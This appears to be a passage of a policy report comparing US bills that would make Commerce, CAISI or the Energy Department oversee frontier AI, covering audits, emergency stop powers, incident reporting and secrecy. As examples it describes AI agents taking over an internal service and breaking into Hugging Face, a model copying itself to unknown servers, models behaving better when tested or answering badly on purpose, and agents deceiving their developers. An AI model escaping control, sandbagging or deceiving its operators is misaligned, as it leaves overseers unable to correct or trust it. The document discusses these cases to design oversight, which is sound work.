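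Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give CAISI a firmer footing. The two bills below would create a center at NIST by statute, and neither had become law by early December. The third proposal is a set of principles. (A larger House draft, the Great American AI Act, would move the center out of NIST.)

| Proposal | The center's or NIST's main job | Autonomy or loss of control | Power over companies |
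|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Test models under voluntary agreements | Mentions neither | None |
| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 | Develop voluntary practices and tests | Autonomous hacking only | No new power |
| Cantwell framework | Set safety standards for frontier models | Names loss of control and escape from tests | Not yet decided |

#### The AI Security and Innovation Act

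The House Science Committee considered H.R. 9363 in late June, before the Hugging Face breach became public. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation to measure AI risks, compare American models with foreign ones and help develop voluntary standards. The center would also offer companies voluntary agreements on testing for risks to national or economic security. The amendment's examples are cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

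The bill does not mention autonomy or loss of control. It instead lists seven threats to a model's security, such as theft of the model and "jailbreaks", in which a user writes prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The director would not have to test for self-replication but could, because the bill allows assessments of "any relevant" AI system.

The bill would help in other ways. The director would be included in any White House process on AI policy, which might have given CAISI more influence in June. The Commerce Secretary could hire up to 15 experts outside the usual pay rules, at rates up to the vice president's salary.

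The bill's funding for the center is modest, at $20 million a year. Transformer reports that lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule blocked amendments above a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The center would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. The bill allows, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the center elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency there. It does not ask him to consider other departments.

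The bill would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a company gives the center to regulate the company's related activities. This would encourage companies to be open. But if a developer told the center that its AI agents had taken over internal servers, another agency with the power to halt the test might be unable to rely on that report and have to learn of the danger some other way. It is less clear whether the ban would cover what the center found in its own tests.

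#### The Future of AI Innovation Act

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), proposed by Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, is closer to NIST's traditional work. Under the bill, the center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The center would have 17 functions, ranging from adversarial testing of models to listing occupations that need more training. With so many functions, a center of 30 people could easily neglect the hard ones.

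The bill comes slightly closer to addressing loss of control than H.R. 9363 does. NIST and the Energy Department would run a testing program that prioritizes several dangers, including "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities", and companies could volunteer their AI agents for testing. An agent that can hack without help is more dangerous if it escapes. But the provisions on the center and testing do not mention loss of control or whether a model would try to escape.

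Its confidentiality rule is stricter than the House bill's in one respect. Only the company and the center could see confidential material that the company volunteered, and the director could share information with other agencies only in aggregate and without identifying details. If a developer confidentially reported that a copy of its model had escaped, the center might not be able to give the FBI the details needed to find it. An exception for emergencies would solve this without much harm to companies' trust.

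#### Senator Cantwell's framework

By October, Cantwell wanted NIST to do much more. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes six principles under which NIST would set safety standards for frontier models. The standards would address catastrophic risks, including loss of control and agents "escaping secure testing environments". Models that can improve themselves in ways that may bypass safety controls would get extra scrutiny.

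Government and private testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies met the standards. Companies would have to report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

The framework explicitly mentions the problem, but it is not a bill. A committee aide said enforcement was undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties. The aide also suggested that private testers might have the expertise to check whether agents deceive their operators or escape, while the government would be better placed to test for weapons risks. That could leave CAISI without much expertise in loss of control, even if NIST wrote the standards.

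The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Democrats will control that Congress from January, so Cantwell may soon chair the Senate Commerce Committee, where she could turn the principles into a bill.

### Would enforcement damage a standards body?

The best argument for giving CAISI the job is that it already has a team that tests models, knows the developers' staff and works with agencies that understand weapons and hacking. Another agency would have to recruit from the same small group of researchers and might take years to become as good. If AI keeps improving at its present pace, the harm from that delay could outweigh the benefit of a perfect legal design.

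There is also precedent for one agency both testing and regulating. The Associated Press points to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets binding safety standards. Carmakers still have to deal with the agency even when they dislike its decisions.

The case against giving the center enforcement powers resembles the case for keeping CISA mainly a helper. It is much harder to compel an engineer to mention that something looked odd than to compel a company to hand over a model. Enforcement could also harm NIST's work outside AI, because NIST relies on companies' engineers to help write standards for cybersecurity and many other fields. NIST also tends to consult widely until people agree, which would be poorly suited to issuing urgent orders.

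This seems to be a good argument against giving CAISI the power to stop developers, but a weaker one against letting it inspect them. Congress already gave NIST a similar power to investigate building failures in a 2002 law, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center. The law lets NIST send investigators to the site and subpoena evidence, and NIST used it after an apartment tower collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. NIST recommends changes to building codes, but other authorities decide whether to adopt them, so the law has not made NIST a building regulator.

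The precedent is imperfect because those investigators arrive after a building has failed, but an AI inspector would need access before an agent escaped. Builders also don't depend on NIST for early advice the way AI developers might. Still, the precedent shows that Congress can give a standards body investigative powers without asking it to punish anyone.

At present CAISI fails at least four of the five tests. It has no statutory duty to watch for loss of control, no right to inspect companies, no power to order them to stop and no assigned command role in an emergency. It does only slightly better on the fifth, accountability. Congress can question Raman and Lutnick, but neither has a relevant duty that it could accuse them of neglecting.

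Congress could fix part of this by adding a sentence to H.R. 9363 that requires the center to test for autonomy, self-replication and sabotage, and to report the results to Congress. Congress would also have to let the center pass urgent warnings to an agency that could act on them. Without that change, the government's best AI testers could discover that a company had lost control of a model and have trouble getting anyone to act on it.

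## Should a Commerce Department regulator take it?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which already has some power over AI companies. In June, the Commerce Secretary took Anthropic's models off the market. Most of the serious bills on frontier AI would add to the department's power by putting a regulator there. The bills differ on what the regulator could see, whether it could stop a developer, and how soon it would start work.

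### The 2024 proposals

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for controlling extreme AI risks. It would have required companies to tell the government when they were developing a frontier model and to get a license before deploying it. The senators suggested four possible regulators without choosing among them: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a body to coordinate existing ones.

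That December, the four of them and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The framework and the bill both addressed misuse and covered largely the same biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Neither would have required the regulator to assess whether a model might escape its developer, although tests of hacking skill would have helped a little with that. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

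### The Great American AI Act

The House draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, goes further and explicitly includes loss of control. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model could do this by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm, so it avoids the difficulty prosecutors would have under the anti-hacking law.

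Developers would have to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. These include "loss of control of such model", which the draft does not define. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the draft, unlike California's and New York's laws, does not require an incident to have caused actual harm. This is an advantage, because an escaped copy of a model might do nothing for weeks.

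CAISI would run the system and get $100 million a year for three years, more than six times its current budget. It would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check large developers every six months, with access to staff, systems and unredacted records. But CAISI would have 27 duties, including work on detecting AI-generated content and a study of weaknesses in the chip supply chain, so only part of the money would go to loss of control.

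Under this draft, no official could order a developer to stop just because a model was dangerous. The Attorney General could seek fines of up to $1 million a day and ask a court to enforce the Act's requirements, but a company could meet every requirement while running a dangerous test. The main provisions would expire three years after enactment, and companies would have a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors, so the audits might run for only about two years.

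The draft was controversial mostly because of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the blocked laws could include all three existing state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

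### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn the core of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress. They introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

The bill gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security rather than to CAISI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office also describes an emergency power. The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if he finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He can issue a provisional order for 45 days, without notice if the danger leaves no time for it. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only with a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order,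 and can then go to court.

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Companies that need a licensed auditor | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Internal deployment | Safety plans cover whether to use a model internally, and the risk that it gets around oversight | Safety plans cover whether to use a model internally; emergency orders can stop that use |
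| Incidents to report | Stolen or leaked weights, failed safeguards, loss of control | Stolen or leaked weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, some deception of the developer |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same, but $10 million for violating an emergency order |
| Start | Safety plans and audits within a year | Rules within 180 days; safety plans within a year |

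The emergency power is a large improvement, and it covers models a company never plans to sell. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the secretary would need to show that a serious risk exists now, not that a disaster is about to happen. He could probably show this if a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra had copied itself to unknown servers. Showing it would have been much harder in June, when OpenAI's staff knew only that agents had taken over an internal service.

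The House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is weaker on loss of control than the June draft in two other ways. It no longer counts "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident that companies must report. It also drops a requirement that safety plans deal with the risk of a model "circumventing an oversight mechanism" during internal use. The new category for deception partly makes up for this, but a company would have to report deception only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

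The size limits are another problem. A laboratory that only did research and had no sales would need no auditor, however much it spent, because even the bill's middle tier requires revenue above $50 million. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so some very capable models may already fall below the threshold.

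The bill also sets no safety standard that a company must meet. Auditors would judge whether a company reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. This test is sensible, but for loss of control the result depends mainly on a probability that experts disagree about.

### The June 27 alarm

OpenAI's first serious warning came on June 26, when its agents took control of an internal service. An alarm went off the next day. The Great American AI Act would have required OpenAI to report this as a failure of safeguards and possibly as loss of control. If the alarm counted as the discovery, the report would have been due 15 days later, on July 12. The agents were breaking into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, so a report filed on time could have reached officials during the attack.

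The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left OpenAI more room to dispute whether the incident was covered. No one had stolen the weights, and no catastrophe had occurred. The company could also have said that it had not lost control, since its staff could still shut down the service, as they did on July 4. Congress could reduce this ambiguity by specifying that a developer has lost control whenever an agent uses a computer, network or account that nobody authorized it to use. It could also require a report within a day if the agent has reached anything outside the company.

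### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the danger was both foreseeable and imminent and met the House texts' thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls". Outside evaluators would examine each developer and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk.

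Commerce would then have to ask a federal court to block the model, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell judges to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

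Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved after its experience in June. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that the company feared rules enforced against itself more than it feared that the government couldn't enforce rules on everyone. Requiring a judge's approval for a long suspension is reasonable, but requiring it before even a short emergency order is much riskier, because the department would have to prepare a detailed case while the model was still running.

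An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had advocated since June. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported four days after the leak that the company would change the draft. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough".

### Three bills in December

By early December the debate had moved toward stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

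Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. The new version still has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, but he and Trahan are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would assess the models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies. Internal monitors matter because loss of control can begin long before a release.

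The SAFE AI Act, by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and public deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model's release.

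| Proposal | Regulator | Who tests or audits | Power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | CAISI | Licensed private auditors | None | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | New Under Secretary | Licensed private auditors | Secretary can suspend it temporarily | Overrides frontier-safety laws |
| Anthropic draft (October) | Commerce | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Overrides frontier-safety laws |
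| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New Commerce office | Private verification organizations | Yes, for dangerous models | Keeps stronger laws |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce office | Private verification organizations | No release without approval | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | CAISI and the Secretary | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Keeps stronger laws |

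SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Hugging Face could then sue OpenAI without showing that anyone at OpenAI meant to break in. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, also mentions civil penalties and limits the emergency power to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

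In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen demanded, at minimum, binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. SAFE appears to meet all three demands. Trahan's revised bill doesn't meet the demand for binding standards, and the original Great American AI Act meets neither that demand nor the one on state laws.

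None of these proposals is law. Congress ends its current session in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Private auditors or government testers?

Supporters of private auditors argue that Congress cannot write detailed rules for a technology that changes so quickly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act that Capitol Releases published. Competition could encourage auditors to invent better tests.

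But auditors can also compete by being easy to please. Charlie Bullock made this criticism of Anthropic's draft, predicting that evaluators would offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by requiring auditors to prove their independence and taking away their licenses if models they verified turn out to have inadequate protections. An auditor can keep its license if it had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice. (Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes that the bill's middle tier of companies would not need a licensed auditor, only a competent outsider to check that they follow their own plans.)

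These are good safeguards, but a market with so few customers may never become very competitive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a similar plan, suggests that with about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. It adds that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. SAFE's choice of government evaluators seems better for managing loss-of-control risk, if Congress pays for enough of them.

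### Limits on how fast models improve

SAFE's most unusual provisions concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. CAISI could require a developer to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what it puts into developing new models. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would, in effect, let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

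The reason for such limits is that safety tests go out of date. Suppose evaluators need six weeks to test a model. If a company releases a better model every six months, the evaluators have time to find problems and ask for changes. If AI researchers shorten the interval to six weeks, the evaluators will finish each report just as the company replaces the model it describes. A limit on growth would keep each new model close enough to the last one for the old results to be useful.

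Limiting growth in capabilities would require an agreed way to measure them, and there isn't one. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed voluntary limits, with capabilities measured by how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Limits on inputs, such as the computing power or the number of AI agents a company uses for research, would be easier to check, because CAISI could compare a company's records with its power meters and chip purchases. But these limits are less exact, because a better algorithm can greatly improve a model without extra computing. A human oversight requirement has a similar weakness, since an engineer who approves a thousand changes a day is not really overseeing them. CAISI would have to specify how many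 changes one person could review and what that person must understand about each.

There are serious arguments against giving any office these powers. A limit would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, and could delay medical and scientific work unrelated to escaping agents. Officials might also set it badly, since nobody has experience with one. It would therefore be sensible to start with reporting to CAISI on how much research AI already does at each company, and to save binding limits for companies whose models are improving faster than anyone can test them.

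### The 18-month delay

SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if the president signed it in the first week of the new Congress, those measures would not start until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI would have to hire evaluators, write standards and answer public comments before it could enforce anything. A rushed standard could also be hard to defend in court. But the powers would arrive in an awkward order. For most of the first 18 months, the secretary could stop a dangerous model but would depend on the company, a whistleblower or luck to find out about it.

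Congress could fix this without rushing the standards. Companies already keep logs and investigate alarms, so they could start reporting serious incidents within 60 days. CAISI could also immediately place a few of its current staff at the largest developers. They would have the right to see records but would not yet have to approve anything.

### Can Commerce promote AI and police it?

Congress created the department's predecessor in 1903 to "foster, promote, and develop" American commerce, and that is still the department's basic mission. Since 2025 the department has run a program to promote exports of American AI. An official whose department promotes a product abroad may be slow to announce that the product is dangerous. The Great American AI Act would create the same tension within CAISI, whose purposes would include both speeding up the adoption of AI and reducing its risks to national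 security.

The department's defenders can answer that it already restricts the industries it promotes. It controls exports of AI chips and has agents who investigate violations, and CAISI's staff understand AI models. Another department would need years to assemble both kinds of staff. The secretary's June letter to Anthropic also suggests that the secretary can say no to business.

The June episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because the secretary was worried about hackers and foreign users. Stopping a misaligned model would mean telling an American company that its research was unsafe, perhaps while the company was ahead of its rivals. Parts of the administration were also hostile to Anthropic, so the episode may be better evidence of the risk that a secretary will single out one company than of this secretary's willingness to regulate all of them. The FRONTIER Act deals with that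 risk fairly well by requiring a written finding and a hearing.

It also makes the emergency power the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make another letter like the one in June harder to justify, though a secretary could still claim to be acting on other grounds.

The department's record on export controls, its best credential, is also under scrutiny. Lawmakers are investigating the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. If lawmakers find that officials missed clear warnings because they wanted sales, the argument for trusting Commerce with AI safety would be much weaker.

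Commerce's record with fishing is a better guide than what happened in June. The department regulates ocean fishing, through the agency that lost the 2024 Supreme Court case about herring boats, and is also supposed to develop the fishing industry. For years regional councils, many of whose members came from the industry, let fleets catch too much of some species. In 2006 Congress required annual limits no higher than the councils' scientific advisers recommended, and overfishing has since declined. Congress was able to leave the job at Commerce, but it had to remove some of the discretion over catch limits.

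Congress did something similar with the Federal Aviation Administration in 1996. After a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, it removed the promotion of air travel from the agency's main duties. (With nuclear power it went further and split the agency in two.)

The FRONTIER Act leaves the hardest judgments to auditors and the secretary, so a conflicted regulator is a bigger problem under it than under a law with firm rules. Such a law could require a developer to stop a test when an agent takes over a machine without permission, and to resume only when an independent inspector agrees. A secretary who wanted to protect a company would then have less discretion to ignore the incident.

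Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and keep the emergency power for himself, so the official in charge of promoting American AI would also decide whether to stop it. Congress could instead have the Senate confirm the Under Secretary for a fixed term and let that official issue brief stop orders. The Commerce Secretary could still overrule an order, but only by sending Congress his reasons in writing the same day.

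## Should the Energy Department take it?

The main alternative to Commerce is the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed using the department in September 2025, about ten months before the Hugging Face breach. Their bill would order the department to study loss of control and would require developers to cooperate, but it would give no one the power to stop a dangerous test.

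### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up an evaluation program. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, so the threshold would be hard to lower.

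Developers' duties would start early. They apply to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a covered model for use in commerce, including a company that has only taken steps to begin a training run. Each developer would have to take part in the program and hand over whatever the department needed for it, on request. The bill's examples include code, training data and the model's weights. A developer that refused would be liable for at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. (In the FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day is the usual maximum.)

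The department would run classified tests and give each developer a report on the risks it found. Within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and it would update the plan every year. The plan would have to cover self-replication, scheming and the automation of AI development, and could recommend a new agency. The program would draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

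The bill would ban companies from releasing a covered model until they met these duties, but a company that met them could release the model even if the tests showed that it often tried to escape. The ban does not cover internal deployment, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The duty to share information could cover models that a company used only internally, but OpenAI could have argued that this duty did not apply to the research prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because the prototype was never "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

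As written, the bill regulates what companies tell the government, not how they run their models. *Review* (2025), an analysis on the trade blog Chemical Facility Security News, called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. That is partly right, since the fines are large and the yearly plan encourages Congress to go further.

### Seven kinds of loss of control

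The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very broad. An AI system meets it by doing any one of these things:

- behaving contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviating from rules that its designers or operators set
- changing operational rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended
- pursuing goals that differ from the ones they intended
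- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaving unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity

Only the last of these mentions harm. A chatbot that answers in English when a user asks for French would technically meet the first, and the stray file an OpenAI agent wrote on April 20, 2026, probably meets the fourth.

The program is supposed to measure how likely such incidents are, but under this definition nearly every model would have one on its first day. The department would have to grade incidents by severity for the results to mean much.

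### What has happened to the bill

The Senate Commerce Committee has had the bill since its introduction and does not appear to have voted on it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). She also included an evaluation program of the same name, again in the Energy Department, in a much larger draft of her own.

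Reactions to the idea have been mixed. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by an analyst at MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, called the bill "an exciting step" with a few small issues. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked Blackburn's draft as a threat to American technological leadership, partly because it tells the Energy Department to study nationalization.

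The breakouts of 2026 revived the bill. In September its sponsors asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this work informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". But Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police", and President Trump called the danger a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support.

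At a hearing on September 30, Blumenthal again urged senators to back the bill. One witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, went further than the bill and recommended mandatory evaluations built into a company's development work and internal use of its models, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December.

### What the department would bring

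The Energy Department already has the isolated networks, computing power and cleared staff that an office for testing frontier models would need. Three of its 17 national laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons. Thousands of people there hold security clearances, and some of the largest computers have no connection to the internet. CAISI would need years and a much larger budget to build anything similar.

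The weapons laboratories also have long experience judging dangerous systems that they cannot fully test. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, but the laboratories' directors must still tell the government every year whether the warheads are safe and would work. They rely on simulations, partial experiments and checks by rival teams. AI testers similarly have to judge self-copying agents without being able to test them fully.

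The 2024 memorandum assigned most of the nuclear testing to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has worked directly with AI developers. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a filter it had built with the agency to spot dangerous nuclear questions in users' conversations. Anthropic's staff could not judge such questions alone because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so NNSA experts wrote a list of warning signs they could share, and Anthropic used it to develop the filter. In preliminary tests, the filter separated worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy.

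### Why nuclear skill is not enough

To test an AI model for nuclear weapons risk, a weapons scientist asks it a question and uses secret knowledge to judge whether the answer is correct and how much it would help somebody build a bomb. The scientist can usually do this without knowing anything about how the model works.

A test of autonomous behavior has no such key. An agent may take thousands of steps, and each may look ordinary, such as opening an account, installing a package or leaving a note for another agent. Whether a step is dangerous depends on what the agent had permission to do and what it was trying to achieve. When GPT-6 Astra attacked the simulated software supply chain in the British institute's tests, the graders had to know that its task was only to finish an exercise and consider whether it had recognized that it was in a simulation. These judgments take experience with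 AI agents and their transcripts, which people don't get from working on warheads.

Unlike a warhead, an AI model may also recognize a test and behave better during it. This could undermine even the department's tests of models for nuclear weapons knowledge, because a model could deliberately give poor answers and a physicist reading them might have no way to tell. The department's nuclear testers therefore need help from people who study deception in models, probably more than those people need help from nuclear physicists.

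None of this rules the department out. Its laboratories employ many computer scientists and cybersecurity researchers, and ten of the laboratories joined CAISI's testing taskforce in 2024. Their staff could learn the work, but the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the department only 90 days to start and no new money.

### The Genesis Mission

The strongest objection to choosing the Energy Department is that it now partners with the companies it would evaluate. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in July that partners had committed more than $800 million, including computing, access to AI models and direct funding. The mission's consortium includes 41 outside organizations, all 17 laboratories and five NNSA sites. insideHPC's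 *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists Anthropic among the first 24 organizations to sign agreements.

The Genesis Mission is growing quickly. The department counted 297 projects in the mission's first year, after adding $159 million of awards in October, according to its announcement *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One of the new projects will build a shared platform for running and designing particle accelerators autonomously. The federal government has committed $5 billion to the mission, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), while the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would provide no money for the evaluators.

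An evaluator who found that a leading model deceived its operators would be criticizing a product that colleagues might use every day, made by a company that might be donating computing to the department. Even without ordering the evaluator to keep quiet, managers could delay the finding by asking for another round of tests before telling Congress. The department should recognize this conflict of interest, because Congress broke up its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, partly for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

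There are two decent replies. First, a department that depends on AI agents has an unusually good reason to find out whether they follow instructions. FedScoop reports that one of the Genesis challenges is to use AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components, and an agent that secretly did this badly could cause enormous harm. Second, Congress could separate the people who evaluate AI from those who promote it. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the Genesis Mission, while the NNSA has its own administrator and a good deal of legal independence. Putting the evaluators under that administrator would help, but the separation would be incomplete because the NNSA's sites also belong to the consortium.

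Some members of Congress have seen no need to separate developing advanced AI from evaluating its risks. A 2024 bill would have given the Energy Department $2.4 billion a year for a single program that did both, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The bill did not become law.

### Secrecy

Representative Lori Trahan said in September that her own bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". She has a point, because the Hawley-Blumenthal bill calls for classified tests and does not require the Energy Department to publish any results. The case for secrecy is strong for tests of nuclear weapons knowledge, where a correct answer is itself a secret, but weaker for tests of autonomy. Testers could keep their exact tasks secret and still publish how often a model tried to escape, without helping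 anyone build a weapon.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes President Trump's June order for letting the NSA's director help set the classified threshold for powerful models and then decide which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centers, which outside organizations run, check the work. The Energy Department would have a similar dual role, designing the tests and interpreting the results. The bill partly deals with this by requiring independent assessments "to the extent feasible".

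Requiring security clearances would also shrink the pool of testers. The government normally gives clearances only to U.S. citizens, which excludes many of the best AI researchers, and background checks can take months. A developer might also need cleared employees to read the report on its own model.

The department's security record would be a concern if it collected model weights from every major developer. Congress created the NNSA in 1999 after security failures at the weapons laboratories. In July 2025, hackers got into the agency's network through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, though the department said few systems were affected.

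### Little practice with software companies

The Energy Department does regulate some businesses. It sets efficiency standards for refrigerators and other appliances, and can fine manufacturers that break them. A closer parallel to AI regulation is a rule that requires American companies to get authorization before they share certain nuclear technology with foreigners. The officials who administer it, at the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, already know how to control the spread of knowledge as well as equipment.

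But a developer may change an AI model every week, while a refrigerator stays the same after it ships. Most of the companies the department supervises closely are contractors that run its laboratories and depend on it for money. An AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars does not depend on the department, and its lawyers would be better paid than the department's. Commerce also has little experience policing AI developers, but its export officials regularly deal with technology companies.

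### Moving CAISI to Energy, War or State

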